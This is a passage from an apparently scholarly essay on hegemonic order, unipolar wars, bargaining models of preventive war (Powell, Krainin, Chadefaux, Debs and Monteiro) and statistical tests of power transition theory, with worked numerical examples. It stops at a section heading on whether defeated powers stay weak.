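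John Ikenberry asks why weaker states accept a hegemon's order when they have reason to fear that it will dominate or abandon them. He thinks the hegemon can reassure them by joining institutions that limit its freedom of action. His *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), describes how the United States offered its partners security and open markets, and how the Western powers bound themselves together in pacts of mutual restraint. His *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* argues that these binding institutions explain why the American alliances outlasted the Soviet threat.

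The postwar order also let former enemies grow. Japan and West Germany became the world's second- and third-largest economies while the United States bought their goods. But both relied on American forces for their defence, so their growth was less dangerous to the United States than an independent rival's would have been.

The institutions also had limits. In 1971 the United States broke a central promise of the Bretton Woods system by ceasing to exchange dollars for gold, and it put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports for four months. Self-restraint is most believable when a hegemon needs its partners' cooperation and would lose it by breaking the rules. The holder of a superintelligence might not meet that condition. The Cato Institute's *A World Imagined* objects that the pursuit of a liberal order has itself caused some of the world's current difficulties.

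### Wars under a sole superpower

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States as the only great power, a situation scholars call unipolarity. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that unipolarity would be durable and peaceful. No other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would fight it for leadership. Second-rank powers would also have less reason to fight one another, because the United States could settle their disputes and they could expect the side it backed to win. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from this role.

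Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011/12), accepted that unipolarity rules out war between great powers but pointed out that the sole superpower could still fight weaker states. The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 per cent. Great powers spent 18 per cent of their years at war between 1816 and 1945, when there were several, and 16 per cent between 1946 and 1989, when there were two.

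Part of this jump comes from the way Monteiro counted, since with only one great power left, there were no quieter great powers to bring down the average. But this cannot explain all of it. Monteiro counted a combined 14 years of great-power war for the two superpowers between 1946 and 1989. Even if all 14 belonged to the United States, it would have been at war for 32 per cent of that period.

Monteiro explains these wars by the position of weak states on bad terms with the United States. During the Cold War, such a state could look to the Soviet Union for protection. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." A weak state without a protector can give way or arm itself, and nuclear weapons offer the surest defence. The United States has reason to stop it from getting them, because a nuclear-armed government is harder to threaten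 or overthrow. This can lead to preventive war, which gives other weak states a reason to seek nuclear weapons sooner. North Korea stopped short of building a bomb through the 1990s but, in Monteiro's account, moved quickly to acquire one after the United States adopted a more aggressive policy in late 2001.

So even a dominant power with a very large lead may have a motive to suppress weak states that are close to obtaining a deterrent. But not all of the wars in Monteiro's count were of this kind. The 1991 war began because Iraq invaded Kuwait and misjudged the American response.

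A superpower could avoid these wars by leaving other states alone, but Monteiro expects those states to fight one another more often if it does. His example is the 1999 conflict between India and Pakistan at Kargil in Kashmir, which broke out while the United States was busy in Kosovo. The example is doubtful because Pakistan had planned the operation years earlier.

Wohlforth (2012) replied that unipolarity was the most peaceful system on record. The years after 1990 look unusually calm whether researchers measure wars, deaths or the chance that a given state is fighting. He thought Monteiro's measure mostly reflected Iraq and Afghanistan. Well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents in those two countries, and a theory about relations between states does not readily explain such campaigns. But he conceded that his earlier argument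 had been incomplete, because a power gap keeps other major powers at peace only if the superpower also chooses to provide security.

The two scholars largely measured different things. Wohlforth's figures show how dangerous the world was for everyone, while Monteiro's show how often its strongest state fought. Neither set shows that preponderance caused the peace among great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union also avoided direct war when both were superpowers, and nuclear deterrence could explain the peace in both periods.

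Analysts also disagree about how long the American lead will last. A critic in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange with Wohlforth and his co-author Stephen Brooks, argued that China needs only enough technology of adequate quality, not the best technology, to compete with the United States.

### Whether providing order requires suppression

Kindleberger wanted a country to stabilise the world economy, but his account does not require other countries to stay poor. Richer countries buy more and can eventually help pay for stability. A hegemon concerned only with order might even welcome a capable successor, since Kindleberger feared "a faltering leader with no heir apparent" in 1988.

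Paying for the order can speed a hegemon's decline, which matters if it wants to remain first. In the earlier example, the hegemon with half of the benefits keeps 5 after covering the cost, while the others receive 15 without paying. Suppose the world economy starts at 100, the hegemon accounts for half of it, and each state's economy grows by its net gain. After five rounds, the hegemon has grown from 50 to about 63, but the others have grown from 50 to about 137. The hegemon's share is now below a third, so its benefit no longer covers the cost and it stops paying.

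If every state had paid in proportion to its size, the hegemon would have kept its half. These invented numbers exaggerate the speed of the decline, but they show that a hegemon can protect its rank by charging others for the order instead of holding back their growth. Charging is also dangerous, as Athens found when its allies revolted over tribute.

Krasner identified another problem, which cost-sharing would not solve. In the long run, open flows of capital and technology may draw investment away from the hegemon and help its competitors learn to build their own industries. He thought that even a very large state could escape this only by keeping its technological lead and continually developing new industries. A hegemon that doubts it can innovate fast enough might instead trade freely in most goods but withhold the few technologies on which its lead depends. Hegemonic stability theory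 is compatible with this selective suppression but does not imply that it is necessary.

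## Bargaining models of preventive war

A hegemon that fears a challenger's growth has a reason to hold it back, but war destroys lives and wealth. Both sides could therefore gain by agreeing beforehand on roughly the outcome they expect from a war and keeping what the fighting would have destroyed. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that accounts of preventive war usually overlook this. A rising state wants to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, so he asked what stops it from offering the hegemon enough concessions, now and later, to prevent an attack.

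Much of the formal work on war since then addresses such questions. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, widely used textbooks have replaced the older picture of states pursuing victory with the view of war as failed bargaining. Most of these models treat each state as a single rational decision-maker. They can show when such a state would fight, but real leaders may fight for other reasons.

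### Why a single dispute should end in a deal

Suppose a hegemon and a challenger disagree over something worth 1, such as territory or influence. If they fight, the challenger wins with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a share *d* of the value. Fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the challenger and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the hegemon. With *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2, the challenger can expect 0.48 from war and the hegemon 0.32, which add up to only 0.8 because the war destroys the other 0.2.

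The hegemon can offer the challenger 0.48, as much as the challenger would get by fighting, and keep 0.52. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that the hegemon's gain from such an offer always equals *d*, however much it has to concede. In a single dispute, a hegemon that knows the challenger's strength should therefore always accommodate it.

But the hegemon may not know how strong the challenger is. Suppose the challenger's chance of winning is either 0.4 or 0.6, and only the challenger knows which. A weak challenger would accept 0.32, while a strong one would insist on 0.48. Offering 0.48 guarantees peace and leaves the hegemon with 0.52. Offering 0.32 leaves it with 0.68 if the challenger is weak but leads to war if the challenger is strong. The hegemon does better on average with the low offer if it puts the chance that the challenger is weak above about 56 per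 cent. A strong challenger can't prove its strength by announcing it, because a weak one would say the same to get a better deal.

Powell doubts that this kind of uncertainty explains every war. In the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler while they were unsure what he wanted. As Britain learned more about his aims, it became more willing to fight, because it concluded that it did not want to give him what he demanded. If uncertainty had been the only problem, better information should have led to a settlement. The simple model can't produce such a war because it always includes a deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

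Another possible obstacle is that some prizes can't be divided. First place in the international order may look like one of them. Fearon accepted this as a logical explanation for war but thought it rarely applied, since states can usually add side payments or link one issue to another. Powell argued that two states could make a deal even over an indivisible prize. They could draw lots for it, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize, and nobody could force it to.

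### A promise the challenger would not keep

The same difficulty can prevent a deal when power is shifting. Powell replaced the single prize with a benefit worth 1 that the two states divide again each period. He then asked how much a challenger that expects to grow stronger can credibly promise the hegemon today.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *t* | The current period |
| δ | The discount factor, which is the value today of a benefit of 1 in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for patient states. |
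| *B* | The value today of all present and future benefits, equal to 1/(1 − δ) |
| *M*₁(*t*) | What the challenger can secure by fighting in period *t* |
| *M*₂(*t*) | What the hegemon can secure by fighting in period *t* |
| *d* | The share of the benefits that war destroys |
| Δ | The rise in the challenger's chance of winning from one period to the next |

To prevent an attack in period *t*, the challenger must offer the hegemon a deal worth at least *M*₂(*t*). It can give up at most the whole benefit this period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, it will never settle for less than *M*₁(*t*+1), because it could get that much by fighting. The hegemon can therefore expect at most *B* − *M*₁(*t*+1) from those later periods, which is worth δ times as much today. The best credible offer is 1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)], and the hegemon prefers to fight if *M*₂(*t*) is larger.

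Since 1 + δ*B* equals *B*, the condition simplifies. Subtracting *M*₁(*t*) from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's inequality for when war occurs:

δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side measures how much the challenger's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value left after each party gets what it could secure by fighting. Fighting occurs when the shift in power is larger than this surplus.

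If the challenger's chance of winning rises once and then stays constant, and both states are very patient, the inequality becomes simpler still:

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the benefits and the challenger has a 0.3 probability of winning now. If the hegemon fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the benefits per period. The table compares this with the most it can expect per period after the challenger has grown stronger.

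| Challenger's chance of winning | Challenger can then secure | Most that is left for the hegemon | Hegemon's share if it fights now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 | Hegemon tolerates the rise |
| Rises from 0.3 to 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | Hegemon is indifferent |
| Rises from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.56 | Hegemon fights now |

The war in the bottom row is wasteful, because a permanent split of 0.65 to 0.35 in the hegemon's favour would leave both sides better off than fighting. But once the challenger could win 0.56 by force, it would no longer accept 0.35, and the hegemon knows this in advance. Even if both sides negotiate sincerely, the problem remains as long as nobody can enforce the agreement later.

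In the bottom row, the challenger need never attack, and the hegemon would survive its rise with 44 per cent of the benefits. The hegemon fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept. The model therefore explains why a hegemon might fight to keep its share, but it does not show that a hegemon must fight to survive.

In the patient version of the inequality, the hegemon fights if Δ is larger than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys only 5 per cent of the benefits, a rise of little more than 5 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20 per cent, the rise must exceed 25 points. If it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough, which fits the common view that nuclear weapons discourage great powers from fighting each other. The challenger's starting strength does not affect the threshold, though war might destroy less when the hegemon is very strong.

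Patience makes war more likely here, because the hegemon fights to protect its future share. For a rise from 0.3 to 0.7, the full inequality holds only if δ is above about 0.79. A less patient hegemon would take large concessions today and leave the later losses to its successors.

### Shifts caused by surprise attacks and concessions

Power can also shift because of what the two sides do in a crisis. If striking first confers a large advantage, a state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival a chance to strike first. Powell shows that this works like any other shift in power. Suppose a challenger would win with probability 0.45 if it attacked first and 0.15 if the hegemon did. With *d* = 0.2, the challenger needs a share of at least 0.36 to refrain from attacking, and the hegemon needs 0.68. These shares add up to 1.04, so no division satisfies both. The result is a preemptive war, which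 can happen even if neither state is rising.

Accommodation can cause a similar problem if the concession itself is a source of power. In 1938, Czechoslovakia was valuable to Germany not only for its territory but also because controlling it would shift the military balance. Each such concession makes the next harder to resist. Even so, in an unpublished 1996 paper that Powell discusses, Fearon found that a hegemon need not refuse these concessions if each is small and shifts the balance only slightly. The conceding state may then give ground repeatedly and never reach a point at which fighting would serve it better.

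A concession that shifts the balance of power suddenly, such as a mountain pass, is more dangerous than one that shifts it gradually. Powell found that how large the jump must be to cause war depends on who makes the offers. If the dissatisfied challenger makes them, it captures all the gains from peace. The hegemon then has nothing to offset its loss of power, so even a small jump can lead to war. If the hegemon makes the offers, it keeps those gains, and the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points when *d* is 0.2. A hegemon in a strong bargaining position can therefore make concessions that would be too risky for one in a weaker position.

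### When deterrence costs more than war

Most of these models include the cost of fighting but not the cost of staying armed. Powell added this second cost and found another motive for war, which does not require a shift in power. A state that can deter its rival may have to pay for the necessary forces forever, whereas a successful war would let it spend the money on something else.

Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of the two states' combined resources that each spends on arms. If both are very patient, at least one of them prefers to attack when

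*d* < *m*₁ + *m*₂ + (1 − *d*)*A*

where *A* is the advantage of arming for war and attacking over being attacked, measured as a difference in the chance of winning. If this advantage is negligible and the two states spend 12 and 10 per cent of their combined resources on arms, a war that destroys 20 per cent looks worthwhile to at least one of them. If they spent 5 per cent each, it would not.

President Eisenhower considered this argument in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. He feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that his duty to future generations might then require him to start a war at the most favourable moment. Powell notes that Eisenhower seems to have believed deterrence would work but worried about the expense. The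 United States went on paying for deterrence for decades and never launched that war.

The calculation assumes that victory removes the need for arms. That assumption is less plausible if the hegemon has other rivals to deter or if the defeated state can rebuild.

### Slow but persistent shifts

Powell's inequality compares one period with the next, so whether it predicts war can depend on how many steps the rise is divided into. In the earlier example, a sudden rise of 40 percentage points leads to war, but four steps of 10 points would each fall below the threshold of 25. Powell and others therefore associated preventive war with large, rapid shifts. This was hard to reconcile with power transition theory, in which challengers catch up over decades.

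Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, extended the model to shifts that continue for any number of periods. He found that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, because a hegemon can look past the next period and compare fighting now with its position at the end of the shift.

Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the challenger's chance of winning rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 over several years. The best peace the hegemon could hope for would give it all the benefits until the rise was complete and 44 per cent after that. Fighting now would give it 56 per cent from the start. If the hegemon discounts the future by 3 per cent a year and the rise takes seven years or less, fighting now is worth more than even this generous peace. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the same is true for rises of up to 23 years. For an almost perfectly patient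 hegemon, only the total size of the shift matters.

The result weakens the case for slowing a challenger down. If denying it technology only spreads the same rise over a longer time, a patient hegemon may still prefer to fight. Denial removes the motive for war only if it lowers the challenger's final strength enough, or delays the hegemon's loss so long that the hegemon no longer cares much about it.

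Krainin also found that a shift in power can cause war after a delay. Suppose everyone expects the challenger's power to stay at 0.3 for ten years and then jump to 0.7. The hegemon can enjoy good terms in the meantime, so it has no reason to fight until shortly before the jump. A long peace during a challenger's rise is therefore weak evidence that the hegemon has accepted that rise.

The cost of arming can also make a long rise dangerous. Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, modelled a challenger that must pay to build up its forces in each period. During the build-up, the hegemon must offer terms that make up for what the challenger could have consumed by fighting early and then no longer arming. Over a long enough rise, these concessions may add up to more than the hegemon would lose in a war, even if each step of the rise is small.

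### Bargaining over power itself

Powell's basic model of preventive war takes the rise in power as given. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why the challenger does not give up some of its future strength to reassure the hegemon. In the base example, a challenger that expects its power to reach 0.7 could agree to stop at 0.5. The hegemon would then tolerate its rise, and the challenger would secure 40 per cent of the benefits instead of the 24 per cent it could expect from an immediate war. The hegemon would have no reason to believe a promise to behave well later, but destroying weapons would reassure it because the challenger could no longer use them to break its word.

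In Chadefaux's two-period model, the states divide both the benefits and the resources that determine who would win a war. He proved that war never occurs in this model, no matter how large or fast the expected shift in power is. A shift in power is therefore not enough to explain a war, and something must also prevent the states from making a deal about the sources of power.

States have made such deals. In the eighteenth century, the French foreign minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of his country's navy to two-thirds the size of the British fleet so as not to provoke a preventive attack. In Washington in 1922, the United States agreed to naval limits with Britain, Japan, France and Italy, although it could have outbuilt them all. Its secretary of state later said that the country had destroyed a whole new fleet of battleships to end the rivalry. After the Second World War, France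 and West Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which made it harder for either to prepare secretly for war while allowing both to prosper.

These examples show that such deals are possible, but not how often they prevent war. Chadefaux argues that successful restraint is hard to see, because a state that expects trouble may never start the build-up. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. The agreements also do not always last. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and France was at war with Britain again within about a decade of Choiseul's fall.

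Chadefaux himself identified several reasons why a deal might fail:

- **Some sources of power come in large units.** A state's first nuclear weapon may change the balance so much that there is no suitable halfway point. Giving it up may leave the challenger too weak to trust the hegemon, while keeping it may leave the hegemon too afraid to wait.
- **Wealth is also power.** A challenger can scrap battleships and still live well, but it can't easily stop its economy from growing. China, for example, might refuse to give up growth merely to reassure its neighbours.
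- **The challenger may be less patient than the hegemon.** If wealth and power are the same thing, the challenger must make sacrifices now to enjoy peace later. An impatient one may refuse.
- **There may be other rivals.** A state that disarms to satisfy the hegemon also weakens itself against everyone else.
- **Governments change.** A new leader may value military strength for its own sake. In 1930 a would-be assassin shot the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi after he had signed a naval agreement that nationalists considered a betrayal.

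Frendem and colleagues proposed another way to stop a challenger's rise, which they call a grand bargain. The hegemon makes a large, lasting concession on condition that the challenger stops arming, and threatens war if it starts again. In ordinary appeasement, the hegemon makes smaller concessions, just enough to avoid war in each period, while the challenger keeps arming. The challenger keeps to the grand bargain because it is better than another round of arming followed by war, and the hegemon does so because the challenger would otherwise resume arming.

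Suppose the challenger's chance of winning a war would rise from 30 to 70 per cent in steps of 10 points, leaving aside the cost of arming. The hegemon could offer the challenger a permanent 35 per cent of the benefits and keep 65, which is more than the 56 it would get from war. If the challenger broke the deal and rose one step, to 40 per cent, the hegemon's threat of war would be credible because the challenger could still gain another 30 points. The challenger could expect only 32 per cent of the benefits from that war, which is less than the deal gives it. If they made the same kind of bargain when the challenger had already reached 40 per cent, one more step would leave it only 20 points to gain, and a patient hegemon would no longer find war worthwhile. A hegemon that waits too long may therefore lose the credible threat that the bargain depends on.

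The model allows both war and a grand bargain under the same conditions, because each stops the shift in power. It does not predict which of them leaders will choose. A hegemon that will not tolerate a challenger's continued rise may therefore still have a peaceful alternative to war. But that alternative depends on a threat of war, so it combines accommodation with something close to containment.

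Frendem and colleagues illustrate the theory with the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia, which ended with their 1907 agreement. British leaders had seriously considered war as they faced the prospect of repeated concessions. The agreement fits a grand bargain, but it also fits Gilpin's simpler explanation that Britain settled with its other rivals to concentrate on Germany.

### Hidden arming and mistaken wars

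A deal to limit power is useful only if the hegemon can tell whether the challenger is keeping it. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make. A government can sometimes hide a weapons programme, which is hard to do with economic growth. Debs and Monteiro asked how this affects the risk of preventive war.

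If the hegemon can detect an arms programme in time, the threat of an attack is enough to deter the challenger from starting one. A challenger that would win a war with probability 0.3 gains nothing by starting a programme to raise that to 0.7 if the hegemon will attack before it finishes. It would pay for the programme and then fight the war while still weak. The challenger therefore does not arm and the hegemon does not have to attack, but this peace still depends on the hegemon being able and willing to fight.

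If the programme is hard to detect, the challenger may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the hegemon with a fait accompli. The hegemon knows this and may attack on suspicion. Always attacking wouldn't work, because a challenger that was sure of being attacked would have no reason to start a programme, and the hegemon would then be attacking a state that wasn't arming. Promising never to attack wouldn't work either, because the challenger would then arm. Debs and Monteiro therefore expect some risk of both secret arming and mistaken war.

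A simplified calculation with the earlier numbers shows that a hegemon may attack even when it is unsure whether the challenger is secretly arming. If it attacks, it gets 56 per cent of the benefits. If it waits, it gets 76 per cent if the challenger is not arming and 44 per cent if it is. Attacking is therefore better on average when the probability that the challenger is arming is above 62.5 per cent. At that threshold, more than a third of attacks would hit a challenger that was not arming.

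Less destructive wars make this problem worse. If war destroyed only 5 per cent of the benefits, the hegemon would prefer to attack whenever the probability was above about 13 per cent. At that threshold, roughly seven out of eight attacks would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro similarly found in their full model that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch them against targets that are not arming. Their main illustration was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

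Inspections could help both sides, since a challenger that is not arming benefits from proving it. But the challenger may want to hide other things from inspectors, such as the weakness of its conventional forces or the location of its leaders. It may also fear that the hegemon will use the findings to plan an attack. The hegemon could reduce these fears by limiting what the inspectors report, but it would then learn less.

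### When suppression is rational and when it is unnecessary

In these models, preventive war is rational if the challenger's rise would leave a patient hegemon worse off than war would, and if the two sides cannot make a reliable deal to limit that rise. The danger is greatest when the source of power comes in one large step, can be hidden and cannot be given back, and when the hegemon can permanently remove the challenger at little loss to itself. Even a large expected shift in power does not make war rational unless the hegemon also has reason to think that visible limits on the challenger's power would fail.

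Several changes can remove the need for war even if the challenger keeps growing. War may become so destructive that no shift in power is worth preventing by force, or the hegemon may expect the challenger's rise to level off below the threshold. The two sides may agree on limits that both can check, or the hegemon may be able to detect dangerous programmes early enough to deter them. The last two still restrict the challenger's power, so they support some suppression in the wide sense used here, but not keeping the challenger as weak as possible.

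Suppression short of war can leave both sides better off than war would. In the base example, suppose the hegemon could keep the challenger from rising above 0.5 by denying it technology. The hegemon would no longer want to fight, and the challenger could still secure 40 per cent of the benefits, which is more than it could get by fighting now. The challenger would prefer to reach 0.7, but not if the hegemon would attack before it got there.

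Harsher suppression could provoke war instead of preventing it, because the same inequality applies to a challenger whose own power is about to fall. If the hegemon's policy would reduce the challenger's chance of winning from 0.3 to below 0.05, the loss would exceed the 25-point threshold, and a patient challenger would prefer to fight at once. The hegemon can prevent a dangerous rise with much milder suppression, but seeking complete safety may lead to war.

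Another assumption of the models is that a stronger challenger will demand as much as it could win by force. Power transition theorists would object that a satisfied challenger might not. If the hegemon could be sure that a challenger wanted only 40 per cent of the benefits, it could let the challenger's chance of winning a war rise to 70 per cent and still keep 60 per cent of the benefits, more than it could expect from fighting. Satisfaction can therefore substitute for a limit on the challenger's power, but the hegemon has to trust that the satisfaction will last through changes of leader and circumstance.

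The thresholds are hard to apply to a real case because leaders can only guess at a rival's future chance of winning and the cost of a war. If a hegemon believes that war would destroy 20 per cent of the benefits and that the challenger will gain 30 points, it should fight. But a small and ordinary error about the cost is enough to reverse that advice, because at a true cost of 25 per cent the threshold rises to about 33 points.

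## Statistical tests of power shifts and war

Bargaining models show when a shift in power could make war rational, but not how often such shifts have led to war. Political scientists have tried to find out from records of wars over the last few centuries. Most of their tests compare states' relative power with the outbreak of war and leave out what the stronger state did to hold the weaker one back, so they are better evidence of when wars happen than of whether suppression works.

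### The founding test

Organski and Kugler published the founding test of power transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared pairs of leading states over periods of about twenty years between 1860 and 1975, measuring power by national output. For each pair, they recorded whether one state was clearly ahead or the two were roughly equal, and whether one overtook the other. Their 1989 review of the theory tabulated the results.

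| Relation between the two states | Observations | Observations with a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 4 | 0 |
| Parity without overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

All five observations of war fall in the bottom row. If overtaking made no difference, this would happen by chance about 1.6 per cent of the time. But that calculation treats the observations as independent, and a world war involves several pairs of great powers at once. If the five observations came from only two wars, counting each war once would leave two wars in seven cases of overtaking and none in the other ten. That pattern would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

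The test also can't show that preponderance is safer than parity without overtaking, because no major war occurred under either. Four peaceful observations are too few to establish that preponderance is safe at all. If the true risk of war under preponderance were 50 per cent, as in the bottom row, all four observations would be peaceful one time in sixteen.

Half of the overtakings were peaceful. The rising states in those cases may have been satisfied with the existing international order, but Organski and Kugler did not measure satisfaction, so their test covers only the opportunity for war, not the motive.

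In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Houweling and Siccama (1988) raised serious objections to the test procedure and extended the test from the contenders for world leadership to all great powers. They found that overtaking was associated with war among this wider group too. This gives the theory more cases, but if two second-rank powers are also more likely to fight when one overtakes the other, the danger may come from rivalry between near equals and have little to do with who controls the international order.

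### When wars start and how they spread

A rising state has reason to delay war and a declining one has reason to fight soon, so it is not obvious when they would fight. Kim and Morrow modelled this timing in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) and tested the model on great powers. They argued that a rising state gets more of what it demands as it grows stronger, so its grievances should not build up as it approaches parity. Reaching 70 per cent of the declining state's power should affect the rising state's demands in the same way as reaching 100 or 130 per cent.

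The important factor in their model is how the two governments regard the risks of war, which change as power shifts. The rising state is generally more willing to fight if it is dissatisfied, tolerates risk and expects the war to do it little harm. William Reed suggested that parity might also be dangerous because each side finds it hardest to judge the other's strength and will when they are nearly equal, so bargaining is more likely to fail. Fogg (2009) summarises his argument in *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

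Kim and Morrow also doubted that power transitions directly cause the largest wars, because no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their view, a transition can cause a small war, which then grows if other great powers have reasons to join. The Thirty Years' War began with a Bohemian revolt against Austria, the First World War with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. Once several powers are fighting on several fronts, a quick victory is less likely, and no strong outsider remains to force a settlement by threatening to intervene. A hegemon could therefore make a general war less likely by keeping local disputes from spreading, even if it did nothing about its challenger's growth.

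Their statistics also showed that researchers must count the support each side can expect from allies. A declining state often looks for allies, so its rival may surpass it in national strength years before the rival's side becomes stronger. The declining state can postpone a transition by accommodating a third country, as Britain did by settling disputes with France and Russia before 1914.

Researchers disagree about whether faster shifts in power are more dangerous. Kim and Morrow found no such effect among great powers, but Fogg did in a much larger sample of more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001. He weighted each pair by the two states' power and the distance between them, because weak states that are far apart, such as Nicaragua and Madagascar, have little to fight about. His result fits Powell's argument about large, rapid shifts. But most of his pairs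 were not rivals for leadership, so his result is weak evidence that a hegemon would be safer if it slowed its main challenger down.

Fogg also found that the state seeking to change the existing order did not usually start the wars that accompanied power transitions. This favours Copeland's account of who attacks over Organski's. It does not show that established powers attacked because they feared decline, since they can also attack over a border or an insult.

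Preventive war depends on how leaders expect power to change, but most tests use only the power that states already have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to forecast states' power and used the forecasts to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war against another. As one state's chance rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

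This is the most direct statistical evidence for a preventive motive, but it covers pairs of states in general, few of which include a hegemon. War is also so rare that a large relative increase in risk can leave peace by far the most likely outcome, so a significant effect does not mean that declining states usually attack. For example, if a forecast tripled a hypothetical annual risk of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, there would still be a 99.7% chance that the threatened state would not attack that year.

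### Tests that include dissatisfaction

Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War*, tried to measure motive as well as power. They treated an unusually fast military build-up as a sign that a challenger was committed to changing the international order, or that a dominant power was committed to keeping it. War was significantly more likely when the two states were at parity and the challenger's build-up exceeded the dominant power's.

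A build-up is visible before the fighting starts, so the measure is not circular. But a satisfied state may also arm because it fears an attack, and a state that has decided on war for any reason will buy weapons first. A hegemon could also take the result as a reason either to stop the challenger from arming or to keep pace with its build-up.

Lemke and Werner applied the theory to regional hierarchies as well as to the great powers. They grouped states into hierarchies by estimating how far each could project its power, allowing for distance and how fast an army could cross the terrain. The historical evidence on travel speeds included missionary records. The resulting boundaries can separate rivals. Fogg points out that Lemke put China and India in different regions because of the Himalayas, although they fought across them in 1962.

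Lemke (2002) extended the work to Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America in *Regions of War and Peace*. Parity and dissatisfaction were associated with war there too, but the increase in risk varied by region. A single figure for the danger of parity would therefore be misleading, even if researchers agreed on how to measure it.

Greve and Levy, in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, argue that scholars have still not measured satisfaction adequately. They think a state's unhappiness with its status deserves more attention, and use Japan's war with China in 1894–1895 as their example. Japan wanted recognition from the Western powers and resented its place in an East Asian order that China dominated, but it also saw Chinese control of Korea as an economic and security threat. A measure based on arms spending would combine these motives in one number.

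Korea was also central to Japan's next war. In 1901 the former prime minister Itō Hirobumi went to St Petersburg and offered to recognise Russian control of Manchuria if Russia accepted Japanese control of Korea. The talks failed, and the two countries went to war a little over two years later. Gill-Tiney (2023), in *Rising Powers, Subordinate Monopolization, and Major Interstate War*, uses this episode to argue that rising powers and established ones usually collide over weaker states. Japan could hardly threaten Russia's core, thousands of kilometres away in Europe.

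Gill-Tiney studied the disputes of 13 rising powers between 1816 and 2010. He found that conflict with other major powers was more likely when a rising power tried to monopolise weaker states' trade or military arrangements than when it left them open to others. If he is right, a hegemon could negotiate about access to third countries without having to limit its challenger's growth. But the sample is small, and a rising power may shut others out because it already expects a conflict.

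### Why states started wars

In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow examined what the states that started wars had wanted, rather than correlating power with war. He used historical studies and documents to classify by motive 94 wars since 1648 that involved a dominant, great or rising power. Some wars had more than one motive, so he counted 107 in total.

| Motive of the state that started the war | Number | Share of motives |
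|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

He says he favoured other motives over standing in doubtful cases. He gave security equal weight in the First World War, for example, although he thought standing mattered more. He also defined security broadly enough to include wars to save a regime. Still, the classifications are one scholar's judgements, and standing and security can be hard to separate. A hegemon may fight to protect its rank because it believes its rank keeps it safe. The count also leaves out the states that were attacked, which usually fought for their security.

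In Lebow's data, no dominant power started a war against a rising one. Dominant powers started about 21 wars, 12 of them against weak states and the rest against declining powers or other great powers. Lebow argues that great powers usually redirected a successful newcomer's aggression towards third parties and then accepted the newcomer as a great power, as they did with Prussia and Russia in the eighteenth century and with Japan after 1905.

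This seems to contradict the claim that hegemons suppress challengers, but much depends on Lebow's definitions. He stops calling a state "rising" once other powers recognise it as a great power, whereas Organski's challengers are typically great powers already. A preventive war against Russia in 1914 would therefore not count as an attack on a rising power. After 1659, Lebow counts only France (until 1815) and the United States (from 1917) as dominant powers, so Britain never qualifies. His data also omit suppression short of war.

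In his data, however, dominant powers started a war about once every 10 to 12 years, compared with once every 26 years for an ordinary great power. Like Monteiro's figures on the United States, this suggests that a strong lead may protect a state from rivals without making it less likely to attack others.

Lebow also identified nine wars since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers. The states that started them lost in every case but one, Prussia's attack on Austria in 1740. In six of the nine, the attacker miscalculated how far the war would spread. These results suggest that a hegemon hoping for a short preventive war takes a serious risk, but they overstate that risk because the group excludes attacks that ended in quick local victories.

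### Whether defeated powers stay weak

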